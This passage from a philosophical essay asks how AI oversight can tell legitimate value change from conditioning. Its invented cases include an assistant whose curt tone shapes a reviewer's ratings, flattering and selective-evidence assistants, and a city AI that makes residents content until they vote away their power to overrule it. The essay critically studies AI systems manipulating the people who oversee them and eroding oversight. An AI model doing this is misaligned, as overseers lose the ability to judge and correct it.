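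Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this constraint alone. Their limit on how far a system may move people from a baseline could rule out Bob's conversion. So could their epistemic-integrity constraint, which requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences not be expected to grow. That constraint doesn't help Helen, because it covers only factual errors and she hasn't made one. Another constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. It may not help Helen either, because she could become less conflicted as the assistant changes her. Kanwal and Tran also want a system to keep people's options open when it is uncertain about their preferences, but Helen's consistent ratings could make it confident. Most of her protection would have to come from the limit on how far the system may move her, which depends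 on the choice of baseline.

They acknowledge that their test depends on when we ask, and mention requiring approval over a longer period as an alternative. If that period included January, Helen's objection would count, but so would Maria's.

### When the higher desires change too

An assistant that makes Helen prefer softened replies could also make her glad that she prefers them. Her first-order and second-order desires would then agree, and asking about a third order wouldn't help if the assistant had affected that as well. Gary Watson pointed out in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order desires are themselves just desires, which raises the question of why they should have more authority than first-order ones. Carlsmith asks the same about Harriet, who has a sadistic wish and also wants to be rid of it. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can identify with a desire decisively, so that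 no further question arises about higher orders, but conditioning might produce that decisive commitment too.

Higher-order desires are still useful as a warning. If Helen says she keeps approving softened replies and wishes she didn't, the company learns that something may be wrong. It learns much less if she says she is happy with her ratings. The company would have a better chance of noticing a problem if it asked her every month, since her ratings might change before her idea of a good reviewer did.

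### How much information is too much

Full information might change the advisor so much that her advice no longer has any authority for the original person. David Sobel argues in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that an advisor who compares possible lives has to know what each is like from the inside. Someone who already knows about other lives can't know some lives this way. For example, part of what it is like to be an Amish person who has never learned about other ways of life is not knowing about them. An advisor could perhaps live each life and then forget it, but she would eventually have to recover all the memories to compare the lives, and it is unclear whose point of view she would then have.

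Connie Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that taking in so much experience would alter the advisor's personality and what she notices and cares about. The actual person could reasonably ask why the reactions of someone so different should settle what is good for her.

Carlsmith gives an extreme version of this worry. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain why to the original Joe, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or his values may have become alien. Similarly, a reviewer who knew everything might regard both frankness and comfort as trivial.

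The natural response is to idealise less. It may be enough for the reviewer to know what patients understood, what they later wished they had known, and how the assistant has been affecting her. She doesn't need to know what every possible life is like. Carlsmith puts more trust in an imagined "ghost" of himself that can go anywhere and observe anything but isn't much cleverer than he is. A comment beneath *On the limits of idealized values* proposes idealising in many small steps, with the person at each step approving the next.

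This is much closer to something the company could do, though someone has to decide which information is relevant. A long series of small steps can also end somewhere the person would have rejected at the start, so she should be able to look at the whole path as well as the next step.

### When reflection has more than one result

People may also reach different conclusions depending on what they encounter first. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She might consider it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would think she had seen the truth. Similarly, if the reviewer first read a complaint from a patient who never learned his odds, she might be sceptical of every later argument for comfort, whereas a grateful letter might make her receptive to them.

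We could vary the order of the evidence and trust only the conclusions that stay the same. Five pieces of evidence can be read in 120 different orders, but the reviewer can try only one, because they can't unread the evidence. The company would need many reviewers, each with a different order, and would have to separate the effect of the order from differences between the reviewers. Still, if nearly all of them reached the same conclusion, the order would matter little.

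Carlsmith's deeper objection is that we have no neutral way to choose the procedure. Facts alone don't determine how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions. If we use whatever procedure the person currently favours, we can't criticise that choice, and many people favour several incompatible procedures. If we use the procedure an idealised version of the person would favour, the reasoning is circular, because we need a procedure to define that idealised version. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could call the brainwashing enlightenment, so Carlsmith considers this kind of self-endorsement too easy to achieve. If a procedure only had to be endorsed by the person it produces, even Helen's conditioning might qualify as ideal.

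The best reply, which he discusses, is that different procedures may agree on enough. His possible idealised selves might value very different things, but he doubts that many would devote their lives to eating bricks. People who can't agree on a voting system can still unanimously reject one under which everyone loses. In the reviewer's case, nearly every plausible procedure would condemn a reply that hid a treatable cancer to keep the patient calm, though some might require telling the patient the odds at once and others might allow a day's delay. Reflection could then rule out serious failures without settling the reviewer's original question.

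Yudkowsky is relaxed about the remaining disagreement. If several end points were each the best by their own criteria, he would accept any of them that was a nice place to live. Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self has final authority. He would treat his idealised selves as possible advisors and accept that he must choose which to follow, partly creating his values as he does so. This is an appealing way to run one's own life but less useful for oversight, because the person choosing might be someone whose values the AI has already changed, like Helen in June.

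### Reflecting with the system's help

A busy reviewer would probably ask her assistant to help her reflect. It could summarise the interviews, list the arguments and answer her objections, which would affect what she read, in what order, and when she felt she had thought enough. Even if everything it told her were true, her conclusion could depend on which true statements it included.

CEV takes this dependence much further, because the AI would predict what people want. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He warns that even a good future would contain things that horrify people today, so the judge might reject it by mistake. If the AI has already influenced the judge, the judge might also approve a bad future by mistake.

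Several independent procedures would offer better protection. Helen could read the original interviews without her assistant, colleagues who had never used it could debate the question, and a system from another developer could argue against her view. Suppose each procedure had a 20% chance of wrongly favouring comfort. If the errors were independent, all three would make this mistake only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three relied on the same assistant's summaries, the figure could be as high as 20%, and adding more procedures that relied on those summaries might not lower it.

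The company could also check whether the assistant could have persuaded reviewers of either conclusion. Carlsmith, who credits Carl Shulman for discussion of the idea, suggests that persuasion is less legitimate if it would have succeeded whatever its content. Suppose the assistant argued for frankness to half the reviewers and for comfort to the other half. If 80% of each group adopted the view it heard, their considered approval would mostly reflect the assistant's skill. If most people in both groups favoured frankness, the reasons for frankness would be a more likely explanation.

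Carlsmith notes that this criterion is imperfect. People born in a different town would have grown attached to that one instead, and few of us think this discredits the attachment they have. He also wonders whether an idea could, because of its content, take hold of every idealised version of a person, whatever precautions they took. Independent procedures would then agree, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Comparing them would still expose a conclusion that the reviewer reached only because of what one assistant chose to show her.

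## Judging how a value changed

Maria and Helen give similar ratings in June, and both are glad they changed their minds. But Maria was persuaded by patients, while Helen was conditioned by an assistant's tone. If we judge a value by how it changed, the company can discount Helen's new ratings without deciding whether frankness or comfort matters more, and it can let Maria's values keep changing. The company would need more than the ratings to tell the two cases apart because, as Kanwal and Tran note, satisfied preferences look the same whether a system respects people's agency or gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

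### The value change problem

Ammann (2023) began a series of essays on this subject with *Premise one*. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* summarises the argument: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems can increasingly affect how values change. AI systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

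People can replace a value, add one or refine one. In Ammann's examples, Anna gives up meat after changing her view of animals, and Bob comes to value compassion as well as courage. Clara first thinks honesty means not saying anything false, then decides it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann's main argument that values really change is that nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have no values about yet and have to form some.

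A sceptic could answer that only the means change. Maria may always have cared about helping patients and has only learned how. Ammann replies that inventing a deeper, constant value explains nothing, because we can do it for any change. This reply is less convincing where better information would reverse the change, since that suggests a change of belief rather than of value. But preferences also change through drift, choice or transformative experience, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. We can't defend such changes as corrections, so how they came about matters more.

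Three of Ammann's invented people come to love jazz:

- Daniel finds jazz so boring that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.
- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed.

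Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up with the same value, so any objection to Elsa's case has to be about how she got there. Ammann judges a value change by how far the person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel acted on an inkling of something good and could have given up at any time. Elsa may have joined the cult freely, but its methods then took away her control. Finley's case is in between, because the recommender optimized for its owner's profits and may have encouraged compulsive viewing, but it didn't coerce anyone. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees and calls her criterion a starting point.

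Helen seems to fall between Finley and Elsa. Nobody drugged her or stopped her from leaving, but she couldn't redirect a process she hadn't noticed.

### Causing change and preventing it

An AI system could cause illegitimate changes just by trying to predict what people want. Ammann uses performative power, a measure of how much a firm can change the people who use its system, to explain this. The more of this power a firm has, the more it can steer its customers towards whatever it predicts, rather than only learning what they like. An assistant that keeps suggesting burgers and fries might narrow someone's tastes until he asks for nothing else, which would make its predictions very accurate. A commenter on Ammann's essay objected that many recommenders consider only the next click, and that clickbait can make people less predictable over time. Ammann agreed that the pressure to make people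 predictable also depends on how firms make money.

Measuring values too precisely can prevent legitimate changes in them. Ammann adapts Nguyen's account of "value collapse". Grades draw students' attention to what is graded and away from other things, such as curiosity. Because people notice less of what the grades leave out, they are less likely to discover that anything is missing. AI could strengthen this effect. A recruiter who reads an odd application may realise that the firm needs something its criteria omit, whereas software that ranks applications by those criteria will give the same application a low score.

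The company could make this mistake while trying to protect Helen. If it held the assistant to the January ratings and showed reviewers only cases that agreed with them, Helen would be safer, but Maria might never have heard from the patients who changed her mind. If a whole society lost such chances to reconsider, that would be a form of lock-in.

### Would she have resisted?

The philosopher John Christman offered a more exact test of whether a value is a person's own. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, begins from the fact that nobody is self-made, so the test can't require people to have chosen all their influences. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes it, the test has three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

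1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Maria passes because she knew the interviews were changing her mind and let them. Helen never paid attention to what was happening. If someone had shown her in February that the assistant turned curt whenever she rejected a softened reply, she would probably have objected, so she fails the first condition. If she had noticed but been too rushed to think about it, her silence wouldn't count under the second condition.

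Christman looks at history because a person's present desires can fit together perfectly after thorough conditioning. He points out that brainwashers could produce a whole life that was coherent. His test is also better than relying on approval after the fact, because it concerns resistance to the process while the desire is developing rather than Helen's opinion of the result in June.

But slow changes are still a problem, because Helen might resist in February, mind a little less in March, and find the assistant's curtness reasonable by May. A later version of the test is whether the person would feel alienated from the value after sustained reflection on how she came to have it. This gives more weight to the changed Helen's judgement. Christman himself had criticised a similar proposal by Robert Young, because strong enough conditioning could make people identify with a desire even after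 learning where it came from.

The test may also assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, a worry Christman considers in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. The company could partly make up for this with its logs, which may show how the assistant's tone varied with Helen's ratings, but it would still have to establish what caused the change in her values. *Moral Change or Noise?* makes the same point about training methods. Developers need to know the mechanism behind a change to choose between giving later judgments more weight, which suits legitimate changes, and using methods that tolerate noise, which suit random ones.

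### Brainwashing that leaves reasoning intact

Alfred Mele's cases show why it isn't enough to check how well someone reasons now. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes one about Beth, a student who also has hobbies and friends. Her professor can't persuade her to give them up, so he has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her into caring more about her work. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on each side and stays home. She deliberates well, but from values that someone else installed.

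As De Marco (2022) explains in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, Mele thinks the change went wrong because the new values bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life, including her capacities to assess, endorse and revise her values. Mele also considers whether a person can get rid of a value afterwards. He calls a value "unsheddable" over some period if the person can neither eradicate nor significantly weaken it during that time.

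Bypassing alone can't be the test, because many everyday influences involve it. Mele imagines Carl, who has resolved not to snack for six months but feels resistible urges to snack every day. If a manipulator used subliminal messages to give Carl one such urge a day, and he gave in about 5% of the time, he would still seem responsible for snacking. Mele's account of when bypassing removes direct responsibility is therefore much narrower. Among other things, the bypassing must be very recent and must suddenly and radically transform the person's values.

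Helen's values changed over five months, so this account wouldn't excuse her. That seems acceptable, because whether we may blame her for a rating is a separate question from whether the company should train on it. She could be responsible for her June ratings even though they are poor evidence of what she would value without the assistant's conditioning.

Mele's approach also works when nobody intends the change. Philosophers discuss a case in which a machine that no one designed sends out random radio signals that happen to alter a man's character. The signals may have bypassed his control even though nobody manipulated him. Helen's assistant could likewise have bypassed her control without anyone intending it.

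### Manipulation without a definition

It would be simpler to say that an illegitimate change is one produced by manipulation, but there is no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families:

| Account | What it explains well | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation bypasses reason | Subliminal messages, if they worked as people imagine | Taken literally, it misses most everyday tactics; taken loosely, it includes graphic warnings about smoking |
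| Manipulation tricks people into faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention | Iago, who leads Othello into unfounded jealousy | Nagging and charm, which need not mislead anyone |
| Manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion | A doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug | Deception that involves no pressure |

Another view is that manipulation exploits reason instead of bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, the manipulator interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and their own deliberation then leads them to the conclusion the manipulator wants. This fits the case of the assistant that reassured the reviewer with false summaries, because she reasoned sensibly from what it told her. Helen's case looks more like pressure, since each rejection brought a slightly unpleasant response.

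Renzo's version requires intent, which an AI system may lack. Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem by defining manipulation as a kind of carelessness, namely influencing people without regard to whether the method shows them any reasons. An assistant trained only to win approval would fit that description. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) identifies manipulation by hiddenness, exploited vulnerabilities and personal targeting, but doesn't require all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers still disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

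### Four questions about an AI system

Even without a definition, we can ask how a system influenced someone. We can ask whether the influence was disclosed, to check for hidden influence; whether the person could contest it, to check for influence that bypasses reasoning; whether other views were available, to check for one-sided influence; and whether the person could leave, to check for the loss of control that Ammann describes.

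Developers could write similar standards into their practices and models. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a measure that has organisations tell users when outputs are meant to influence their decisions. Another measure leaves the hardest part, defining criteria to separate legitimate influence from manipulation, to each organisation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out a principle of influencing people only through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument.

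Four invented cases show how the questions can disagree:

- **Tutoring.** A school requires a ten-year-old to use an AI tutor, which picks puzzles she will enjoy. She becomes fond of mathematics.
- **Flattery.** A writing assistant tells a young novelist that its settings make it encouraging, then praises every draft. He comes to care more about praise than about writing well.
- **Selective truth.** An assistant shows a reviewer twenty real letters from patients who were grateful for softened replies, and none of the twenty from patients who regretted them. She comes to put comfort first.
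- **Companionship.** A lonely man talks every evening to an AI companion that never pretends to be human. After a year he cares less about having friends.

| | Disclosed? | Contestable? | Other views available? | Free to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Partly | A little, and more as she grows up | Yes | No |
| Flattery | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Selective truth | No | Only the letters she sees | Yes, if she knows to look | Yes |
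| Companionship | Yes | Yes | Fewer as he sees fewer people | Formally, but at a growing cost |

Most people would accept the tutor, although the pupil can't leave. Her parents and teachers can object on her behalf, and she can later reject part of her upbringing, as any child can. Habermas treated upbringing differently from genetic design because children can later reject it. Learning mathematics may also make her more independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more career options and makes her more self-critical. Arguably, the teacher undermined the student's autonomy briefly but increased it overall.

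The answer to three questions is clearly yes for the novelist's assistant, but the case still seems worrying. The novelist knows about the flattery and enjoys it anyway, and a compliment gives him no argument to dispute. Disclosure and the freedom to leave don't help much against an influence that people like.

Selective truth is the reverse, because disclosure could solve much of the problem. If the assistant said "these are twenty of forty letters, and the other twenty disagree", the reviewer could ask for the rest. Being able to leave wouldn't help her, because she doesn't know there is anything to get away from. But no disclosure can make a presentation entirely neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear 10% die. Both figures are true, and a doctor who gives both must still put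 one first.

The answers about the companion change over time. In the first week, the man can easily leave and has friends to consult. With long use, the companion may take over things he used to do for himself, such as forming his own reasons or consulting someone who might disagree. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) calls this substitution. It concludes that surface consent isn't evidence of autonomy, so disclosure can't be the only safeguard. A company would need to ask the questions again after months of use.

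None of the four questions covers who benefits from the influence. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that nudges someone to stand up. If their vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge supports them, but if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's requirements, it may be exploitative. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends judging a robot's influence by the user's own goals as well as the designer's. This is a sensible addition when the user's goals are stable, but for Helen we would again have to choose between her January and June goals. Disclosing who benefits would avoid that choice and let her decide how much this matters.

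### Everyone has influences they didn't choose

Christman asks only whether people would have resisted an influence, and Ammann how much control they had over it. People can pass both tests with values they absorbed unthinkingly, if they would have accepted the process and could have changed course. This is a reply to any critic who repeats John Harris's objection to Habermas, that by such standards nobody would ever have been autonomous.

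Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't excuse all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't help bumping into people, and who uses the opportunity to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, the company's assistant must have some tone, but that doesn't justify a tone that rewards particular ratings.

A more basic objection is that there is no principled difference between advising someone and manipulating them. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people call an influence manipulative when they trace an action to someone else's free will instead of the person's own, and that this way of thinking is incoherent because all desires have causes. The better an AI system could predict a person, the less sense the distinction would make.

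The objection is strong against anyone who thinks real choices have no causes, but Mele's approach doesn't need that assumption. Maria's new values had causes too, but her own assessment of the evidence was among them. If the patients had told her they wanted their odds at once, she would probably have kept her old view. Helen would have changed hers regardless of what was good for patients, as long as the assistant rewarded the same ratings. This is a difference in how the causes worked, and a system that could predict both women perfectly could predict this difference too. The difference doesn't yield a formula that developers could train on, which is the essay's goal.

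The essay rejects the alternative of an AI system that informs people without caring what they conclude, because a good explainer has to notice confusion and look for ways to clear it up. An assistant that didn't care whether the reviewer understood the survival figures would explain them badly.

### When the standard of legitimacy changes

The belief that people should be able to contest what influences them is itself a value, and an AI system could weaken it. Reviewers who had relied on assistants for years might see nothing wrong with letting one choose everything they read. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* raises a version of this worry, that the standard may not stay stable if AI systems learn from human judgment which interactions are good and the culture behind that judgment can shift gradually. A person might also want her choices to be formed in an unusual way. Christman allows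 that she could autonomously choose almost any such process, and he would still count her as self-governing.

Ammann's best reply is that people with very different values have reason to protect the freedom to revise them. She borrows John Rawls's thought experiment in which people design a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Not knowing whether they would be like Maria or one of her critics, they would want everyone to be able to change their minds. She also appeals to John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been wrong about what matters and should leave room for correction. These arguments don't depend on anyone's view of frankness or jazz, so a change in those views wouldn't undermine them, but they won't persuade someone who no longer cares about being able to change her mind.

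A related worry is that the criterion forbids some changes that nearly everyone would welcome. If the assistant's tone had cured the reviewer's prejudice against patients with foreign names, she would have become fairer by an illegitimate process. One of Ammann's readers compared such cases to a hanging bridge that people can cross safely only if they don't stop halfway. Ammann accepted this consequence because she thinks abandoning legitimacy risks much worse. Her standard would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless they could somehow back out.

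### Fair conversations and a changed population

An assistant could pass every test in each conversation and still change a population. Suppose 1,000 reviewers use an assistant that gives both sides of the argument but always puts the case for comfort last, where it is slightly more persuasive. At first, 700 reviewers favour frankness. Each month, 4% of those who favour frankness switch to comfort, and 1% of those who favour comfort switch back. These figures are invented:

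| Time | Reviewers who favour frankness |
|---|---|
| Start | 700 |
| After 1 month | 675 |
| After 1 year | About 470 |
| After 2 years | About 346 |
| Eventually | About 200 |

In the first month only 28 people switch to comfort, and all of them can explain why. They have heard both sides, and they can object or stop using the assistant. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that personalised influence accumulates over long interactions, and in this case it also accumulates across people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's objectives gradually become its users' own preferences. If the company's objective were to win approval for softened replies, its records would show only reviewers who had sincerely come to approve of them.

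Political procedures have the same weakness. A party that redraws electoral districts to its own advantage needn't deceive or pressure any voter, but people still call the result manipulated. We have to look at the whole map to detect this. The company could likewise ask whether reviewers as a group had a chance to notice the trend and reverse it. To give them that chance, it would have to publish the monthly totals and let reviewers change the order of the arguments. Randomising the order would remove this bias, though perhaps not others that nobody had thought of.

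Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. She says the comparison goes surprisingly deep but doesn't develop it. People who lose a fair election, for example, have reason to accept the result even if they don't think it wise, partly because they can campaign and vote again. Similarly, a company that disagreed with Maria could treat her ratings as a real overseer's judgment and keep arguing with her.

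The parallel also shows that a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good value. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, notes that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, and distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. Maria could have reasoned carefully, consulted widely and still reached a view that harmed patients. Her new value would be her own, but the patients would have good reason to object to it.

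## The case for letting the standard move

If patients objected to Maria's new view, they would be judging it by values that have also changed over time. In 1961, Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital, and about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at another hospital in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. Most of the doctors in the first survey would have seen the reviewer's January commitment to frankness as value drift.

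Medicine had no fixed standard on this point, yet in both years hospitals still investigated mistakes and disciplined bad doctors by the standards of the time. On this view, overseers need values to judge by at any given time and a way to revise them, but no value has to stay the same throughout.

Keeping the standard fixed could also have done harm. If a hospital in 1961 had trained an assistant on its doctors' judgments and never updated it, the assistant would still be hiding diagnoses from patients. Reformers may only need values that they aren't questioning at the moment, rather than the deeper, unchanging value that C. S. Lewis would say they need. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Moral reform could work the same way, relying on some values while revising others, without any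 value being permanent.

### Hanson on descendants

In *AI is Acceleration*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that most complaints about AI are complaints about the future, which AI may only bring sooner. Descendants have always changed their priorities, norms and values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually become powerful enough to win most conflicts with them. Their ancestors still made great sacrifices to help them prosper. Hanson counts AIs among our descendants and expects the same to happen with them. To prevent it, he says, ancestors would need "unprecedented powers over descendants".

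Hanson made a related argument in 2025 in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that we can infer little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful, so it will probably want something worthless to us and kill us to get it. Hanson objects that selection and training change human descendants too, so the same argument would apply to them.

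One of his readers replied that a good engineer can change an engine's design and still have a working engine, whereas random changes to the design will break it. By this reasoning, good values survive because people who hold them deliberately pass them on. We can then accept descendants whose values differ from ours without accepting every process that might change those values.

Another reply is that AI would change values faster. Hanson doubts that the clock time a change takes matters as much as how much the creatures concerned experience during it. This may be right about AIs, which could experience a great deal in an hour, but human overseers can't speed up to match. The two surveys of doctors were eighteen years apart, which left time for patients and colleagues to argue, whereas the reviewer's ratings changed in five months.

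### Carlsmith's reply

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith finds two claims in Hanson's position. The first is that AIs will be more like us than people who fear them expect. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for this, since training AIs to do human jobs may not give them human values. The second is that future humans will be less like us than we expect, even without AI, and that little of this change will come from reflection.

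He takes the second claim more seriously but concludes that if people's values were going to drift until their world seemed worthless to us, we would have a reason to influence the future more rather than less.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. We are, but Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. A future population devoted to maximising suffering would also be glad we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, to have left us alone. If we could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But if reason had little to do with the change, as Hanson believes, Aristotle might have stayed horrified by abolition, and it is unclear why his example should reassure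 us about our descendants.

This test relies on reflective endorsement, so it gives no clear answer if reflection could have led Aristotle to several different conclusions. Carlsmith is also uneasy about controlling what future people value, and he wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. His distinction between creating people and brainwashing them helps less with overseers, who already have values when an AI system starts to influence them.

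### How AI could hold values still

People who want values to keep changing have their own reason to worry about AI. Suppose the company trains its assistant on ratings from reviewers who mostly favour frankness. The assistant drafts frank replies and gives the usual arguments for them. New reviewers learn the job from these drafts and approve more of the same, and the company trains the next version on their approvals. Nobody has given the system an objective that preserves old values, as the initial reward objective does for one person, but fewer and fewer reviewers see a reply that might change their minds. Ammann's worry that AI could prevent legitimate value change would then apply to a whole society.

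Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modeled a similar loop mathematically. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person combines their own noisy measurements with the AI's answer, which the AI derives from everyone's earlier estimates. People treat that answer as independent evidence, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back.

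Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group settles permanently on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and everyone eventually finds the right number. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21 and nobody does, because confidence in early errors grows faster than new measurements can correct it. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an answer less when it comes from a larger group, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. The unknown number has a correct value, but the choice between frankness and comfort may have no correct answer. We can use the model to explain how a group could become far too sure of its values, but not to determine which values it should have held.

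They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline will be good for future generations. The authority summarised everyone's opinions and repeated the summary to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, since one language model played every part and the researchers told each simulated person how far to trust the authority.

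Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year to measure how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a newer version replaced an older one, as we would expect from the loop if the new versions had learned from recent users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, they estimated a drop on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and aren't certain why variety fell. People may have begun using the chatbot for different tasks while their values stayed the same.

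### When assistants remember who people were

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider a future in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. They simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants and used no data from real people. In the simplest version, three things change over time: the user's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values E that best suit current social conditions. At each step,

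- V changes by α(M − V) + w(E − V);
- M changes by λ(V − M).

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them, w is how quickly the user learns from society, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. The full simulation adds the influence of other people and some random exploration.

Because M is built from the past, the assistant pulls users back towards who they were. If E moves at a steady speed, the user ends up behind it by the distance E covers in (1 + α/λ)/w steps. With w at 0.05, the lag is:

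| Assistant's pull, α | Assistant's updating speed, λ | User's lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

A stronger pull always increases the lag, while faster updating reduces it. An assistant that updated instantly would add no lag, but it would keep no record of earlier values that overseers could use to spot a change for the worse.

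Tomašev and colleagues also modelled a sudden change in social conditions. Users with strongly influential assistants took much longer to adapt, and they kept using the assistants throughout. People in the model stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, but these users' values still matched their assistants', although both were out of date. The researchers call this a trust trap, and sycophancy makes it harder to escape by hiding any mismatch that does appear.

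Institutions can slow down too. In one extension of the model, social conditions move partly towards what people currently value. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from society, conditions move half as fast as they would under outside pressures alone. The fraction falls to a third when α equals λ, and to a seventh when α is five times λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

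Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants pull people towards their past, so their model can't show whether real ones do. E also counts as the right direction in the model. They propose weakening an assistant's pull whenever the user falls behind E, but no developer could measure E directly, and keeping up with it isn't always good. If society began to reward people for informing on their neighbours, someone who refused would count as maladapted. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't separate adaptive change from harmful change, and that attachment to older values could protect people when a society starts to erode human rights.

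### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The case for a moving standard can combine three claims:

1. Values change.
2. Some changes are improvements.
3. Whatever values result are acceptable.

The surveys of doctors support the first claim, and the abolition of slavery supports the second. The third doesn't follow from either. Scientific theories also change, sometimes for the better, but that doesn't guarantee that whatever theory people end up believing will be true.

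The second claim even counts against the third. If abolition was an improvement, something was wrong with slavery while most people accepted it. But if any values that result from change are acceptable, so were the values of slaveholding societies, which also resulted from earlier change. Abolition would then have replaced one acceptable set of values with another.

A defender of the third claim could say that people can judge values only by other values, and that future people will use their own. This may be true, but present people also have values, and it doesn't follow that they should defer to future people's. A more careful view is that overseers should judge by their current values and remain willing to revise them. This is enough to reject an assistant that would hide diagnoses forever, and it doesn't require anyone to approve of every future.

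### A contented population

An invented example shows how much the third claim matters. An AI system runs a city's housing, transport and clinics, and residents can overrule any of its decisions by a vote. The system never lies or threatens anyone, but it makes leaving decisions to it very pleasant. Over thirty years, the share of satisfied residents rises from 60% to 95%, and the share who care about being able to overrule the system falls from 90% to 10%. The residents then vote to abolish that power permanently.

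Anyone who accepts whatever values result has no reason to object here. The residents' contentment also deserves some respect. People gladly leave water treatment to engineers. An older resident who misses the votes might hold an outdated view, like a doctor from 1961 who thought frankness with patients was cruel.

But the residents' satisfaction has become poor evidence that the city is well run, because the system can influence what they want. They might have been just as satisfied with worse housing. While residents could still overrule the system, a few who were dissatisfied could campaign and perhaps win. The final vote ended that power, so even a majority that changed its mind would have no way to act.

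People who accept changing values because change has corrected past errors therefore have a reason to oppose that vote. Abolition, for example, required people who disagreed with existing practice and had some way to alter it. But opposing only the final vote may be too late. Tomašev and colleagues observe that human control requires noticing when to override a system as well as being able to do so. Residents who hadn't examined a housing decision in twenty years might have lost the ability to notice when one should be overruled long before they gave up the power to overrule it.

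### What someone who accepts change can still object to

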